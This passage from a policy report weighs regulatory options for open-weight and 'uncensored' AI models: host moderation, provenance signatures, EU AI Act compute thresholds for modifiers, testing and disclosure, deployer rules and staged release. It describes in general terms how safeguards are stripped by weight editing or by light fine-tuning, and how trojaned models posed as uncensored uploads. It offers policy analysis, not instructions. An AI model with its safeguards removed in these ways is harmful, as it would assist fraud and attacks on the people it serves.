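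A broad ban would also affect people with good reasons to want these models. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. The balance of benefits and risks may be different for translators and novelists, who are rarely considered in debates about hacking.

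#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would support models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he did not explain how the site would treat models without safeguards.

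Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and is, by its own account, the site's largest contributor, so it will moderate its competitors' models as well as its own. As a chip seller, Nvidia gains when more people run models themselves, which gives it a reason to keep the site permissive. But it is also a much larger target for governments and courts than Hugging Face was, and might remove controversial models to avoid trouble. It is too early to tell which pressure will be stronger. Either way, a few decisions by Nvidia could change whose modified models are easy to find.

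### Redistributors

Most redistributors seem to fall outside the AI Act's rules for model providers, because compressing a model involves little or no training and reposting an available model doesn't put it on the market for the first time. Acting against the few busiest accounts might slow the spread of uncensored models for a while, but those accounts also serve people who want ordinary models in a smaller format.

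A lighter duty would be to record where each model came from. Software can calculate a short fingerprint from a model file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one weight. A developer could publish the fingerprint with a digital signature. A redistributor who compressed the model would sign the new file's fingerprint and link it to the original. Anyone downloading the copy could then check who made it and which model it came from.

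Conversion software could produce these records automatically, so they would take little work even for the student who has converted more than 26,000 models. They would make it harder to pass off a tampered file as a trusted person's work, which is a real danger. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. At least two claimed to be uncensored models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available through Ollama.

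A signature can't show how a model behaves, and a dishonest redistributor can leave it out or sign a false description. The role-play service that renamed two uncensored models to hide their origin would have had no reason to keep the records. Hosts could refuse unsigned files, but that would exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone in China who publishes a model that discusses Tiananmen freely.

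### Modifiers

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission therefore proposed that this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Modifiers below that level normally have no duties as model providers. The guidelines, published in July 2025, are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026, though it isn't clear whether this includes the threshold for modifiers.

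#### How much computing a modification takes

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose someone retrains all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens. The modification takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is about 70,000 times what the modification used. At the speed of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, and again assuming $3 an hour per chip, the modification would cost about $4 and reaching the threshold would cost about $275,000.

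The gap is usually even wider when the original figure is available. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, or 500,000 times as many operations as in the example. For someone who retrains a whole model, the number of weights cancels out, so the test is whether they used more than a third as much text as the original developer.

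Almost nobody who modifies an open-weight model uses a third of the original training compute, the threshold set by the European Commission. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on a model pretrained on 550 billion, around 600 times too few to reach it. Weight editing, the most common way of removing refusals, involves no further training. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications are likely to meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

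#### What the test misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much the modifier has added to its abilities, but a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. In the experiments described earlier, a little computing had large effects: training on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, and training on a few thousand articles shifted a model's account of Chinese politics.

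The Commission could still look at factors other than computing, because its underlying test is whether the change is significant, and it promises to consider each case individually. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model might significantly change its systemic risk. A change of political slant would be less likely to count as significant, since it needn't affect the model's generality, capability or systemic risk.

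Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary open-source model has to describe the training data used for the change and have a copyright policy, but users would not learn from either that the model had stopped refusing requests. Only the provider of a systemic-risk model has to test for risks and reduce them. Some hobbyists may be outside these rules whatever the threshold, because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free.

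There is also a good argument for the high threshold. If every fine-tune brought legal duties, small projects for neglected languages would have to do paperwork that Google could easily handle but they could not. Many would stop publishing, and users would have fewer alternatives to the large developers' models.

The Commission's guidelines hold those who make extensive changes to a model responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests that developers of the most powerful models should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and allow for them in their own assessments.

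#### Testing and disclosure

Requiring modifiers to test a derivative and disclose how it behaves would address the changes that a compute threshold misses. The modifier would put the same requests to the base model and the new one, in each language its users speak, and publish the differences. Testing both models in two languages with the 440 requests that Hawkins and colleagues used would produce 1,760 answers, which is a small job for a company. The company adapting a model for Brazilian customers would discover that it had accidentally weakened the model's refusals in Portuguese.

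Testing would be more of a burden for hobbyists who publish dozens of experimental merges. Hosts could run the tests for them, but with more than 100,000 new models a month, this would require at least 44 million answers a month in a single language. Testing only models that pass a certain number of downloads would be more practical and would still cover most use, because a small share of models accounts for most downloads.

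Disclosure has two further problems. First, modifiers can advertise a low refusal rate, and one mentioned by Stokel-Walker already boasts that a model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Second, somebody has to choose the questions. Most countries would accept a list limited to fraud, malware and similar crimes, but if governments added questions about religion or disputed territory, the safety test could become a test of political conformity. Publishing the answers without setting a pass mark would reduce that danger.

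### Deployers

Companies that run models as products are easier to supervise than people who modify models, because the companies have customers, bank accounts and usually an address. Rules for deployers can also target a particular use. A product that sexualises strangers' photographs and one that writes erotic fiction may both be built on an uncensored derivative, and only the product shows which use the company is selling.

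The EU has added a prohibition of this kind for AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), companies may not offer a system for creating such material, or offer one without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, and deployers may not use a system to create it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it leaves text-only role-play services to other laws.

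What counts as a reasonable measure is less clear when the weights are open. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and output review. A company running its own service can keep all of these working. Someone who publishes an open-weight image generator can supply them, but anyone who downloads it can remove them. If courts required safeguards that survive modification, few developers could publish such a model.

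Other EU rules require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and AI agents to also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, according to Mayer Brown. Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bots disclosed neither. The rules don't require a company to name the model it uses, so a customer may know that an answer came from AI without knowing whose model, or whose modification, produced it. A duty to name the base model and the modifier would cost businesses little and would have exposed the renamed models described earlier.

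Stricter duties will apply from December 2027 to uses such as education and recruitment. The Commission's draft guidance would class software as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for filtering job applicants. The company supplying the software to an employer would then have to show that the whole system was suitable, whether any bias came from Alibaba, a hobbyist or the supplier's own instructions. This puts responsibility on a company that can test and correct the product. But a small supplier may have to investigate behaviour its product inherited from a model whose developer discloses little.

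### Users

Fraud and blackmail are crimes whatever tools people use, so governments can punish misuse without restricting which models people may own. This barely affects honest users. But police usually act after someone has been hurt, and they may never reach a scammer in another country. Preventing misuse is even harder when people run models at home, because the authorities would have to monitor private computers to detect it.

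Developers and hosts could check people's identities before a download. The European Commission accepts user verification as compatible with an open-source licence if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But the licence must also let users pass the model on, so a check applies only to the first download. One verified person could repost the weights for everyone else, much as people reposted WizardLM 2 after Microsoft withdrew it.

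Identity checks might nevertheless deter casual misuse and help investigators. But they would do the most harm to people whose government might punish them for wanting a particular model. For example, a dissident seeking an honest account of the Tiananmen crackdown has more to fear from a list of users' names than a fraudster with a stolen identity does.

### How freely developers should publish weights

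Rules for hosts, deployers and users take effect after the weights are public. Governments and developers also disagree about which weights should be released.

#### Open release with monitoring

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, but also too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it and be ready to act.

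The report relied on *marginal risk*, the additional risk that a release creates compared with closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if every library has the same explanation. This approach keeps regulators from blaming a new model for existing dangers, but the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Judged by its score in Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro added no risk compared with DeepSeek's rival model but a great deal compared with its own predecessor. Total risk can also rise in small steps if each release is compared only with the best existing one.

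Supporters of open release make a strong case for its benefits. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, argues that it lets businesses, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and that it spreads leadership in AI across more companies and communities. Independent researchers can also examine open models in ways they can't examine closed ones. Most of the evidence about inherited censorship and fragile safeguards exists because outsiders could download the weights.

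Monitoring may reveal that a released model is helping attackers, but by then nobody can withdraw the weights. This matters less for fraud, where the early evidence suggests that models gave criminals limited help, than for a capability that could cause a disaster the first time someone used it.

#### Conditional or staged release

Staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, is meant to reveal problems while the developer can still act on them. It also lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have unrestricted copies. Everyone else has to wait, and the developer decides who gets early access.

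Delaying a release does not fix a problem that the developer misses or accepts. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September, after the weights were public, that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed. A staged release is therefore much more useful if the developer sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum score for a version that testers have deliberately modified, and withholds the weights if that version exceeds it.

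#### Restriction above a capability level

Some people think developers should never release the weights of certain models. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned in November 2026 that open models were nearly as good as the leading closed ones, so frontier capability was available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, but the concern doesn't depend on his motives. If one user could cause enormous damage and no safeguard survives modification, keeping the weights private may be the only reliable protection.

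Setting the level would be difficult. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and tests of a model's hacking or biology skills can miss abilities that a skilled modifier would bring out. A restriction in one country would achieve little if developers elsewhere published equally capable models. Restriction would also leave the most powerful systems under the control of a few companies, the concentration of power that Howard warned about.

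The rule's effect on pluralism would depend on how high the threshold was. Many community projects use fairly small models. Typhoon, for instance, started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which a high threshold would leave open. Communities would lose more if small models served their languages badly and only the restricted ones worked well.

One option between open weights and a fixed model is for a developer to keep the weights on its own servers and let customers fine-tune the model there. A religious organisation could change how the model discusses family life, while the developer continued to block help with fraud. But the developer could also block changes it disliked for other reasons, or end the service. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, also favours a middle way, in which people can customise models without removing all their safeguards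 (何). No one has yet shown how to guarantee that customisation will leave some safeguards in place when a model's weights are public.

### The options compared

| Option | Point of control | Harm addressed | Effect on value diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing before release | Developer | Dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss | Small, unless the results stop the release |
| Staged release | Developer | Attackers getting new abilities before defenders can prepare | Small, since communities get the weights later |
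| No public weights above a capability level | Developer and government | Rare but very severe misuse | Depends on the level; the strongest models keep their developers' values |
| Licence restrictions | Developer and courts | Misuse by identifiable companies | Small if narrow; vague terms deter lawful uses |
| Removing models advertised for crime | Host | Easy access to ready-made tools | Small |
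| Removing all uncensored models | Host | The same, plus misuse of general models | Large, since fiction, translation and dissent lose out too |
| Provenance records | Redistributor | Tampered files and hidden origins | Helps people choose, but can expose anonymous modifiers |
| Testing and disclosure | Modifier | Accidental or concealed changes in behaviour | Helps people choose, unless the questions enforce one political view |
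| Rules for products | Deployer | Image abuse, discrimination and undisclosed bots | Small, since the weights stay available |
| Criminal law | User | Fraud and other crimes | Very small |

Some of these options can undermine each other. If a host removed every model labelled "uncensored", modifiers who wanted to keep their models online would drop the label. Users would then lose the main sign that a model has no safeguards, and researchers would lose the main way of counting such models. A host that wants honest disclosure therefore has to allow some models that are openly labelled uncensored, and remove only those built or advertised for crime.
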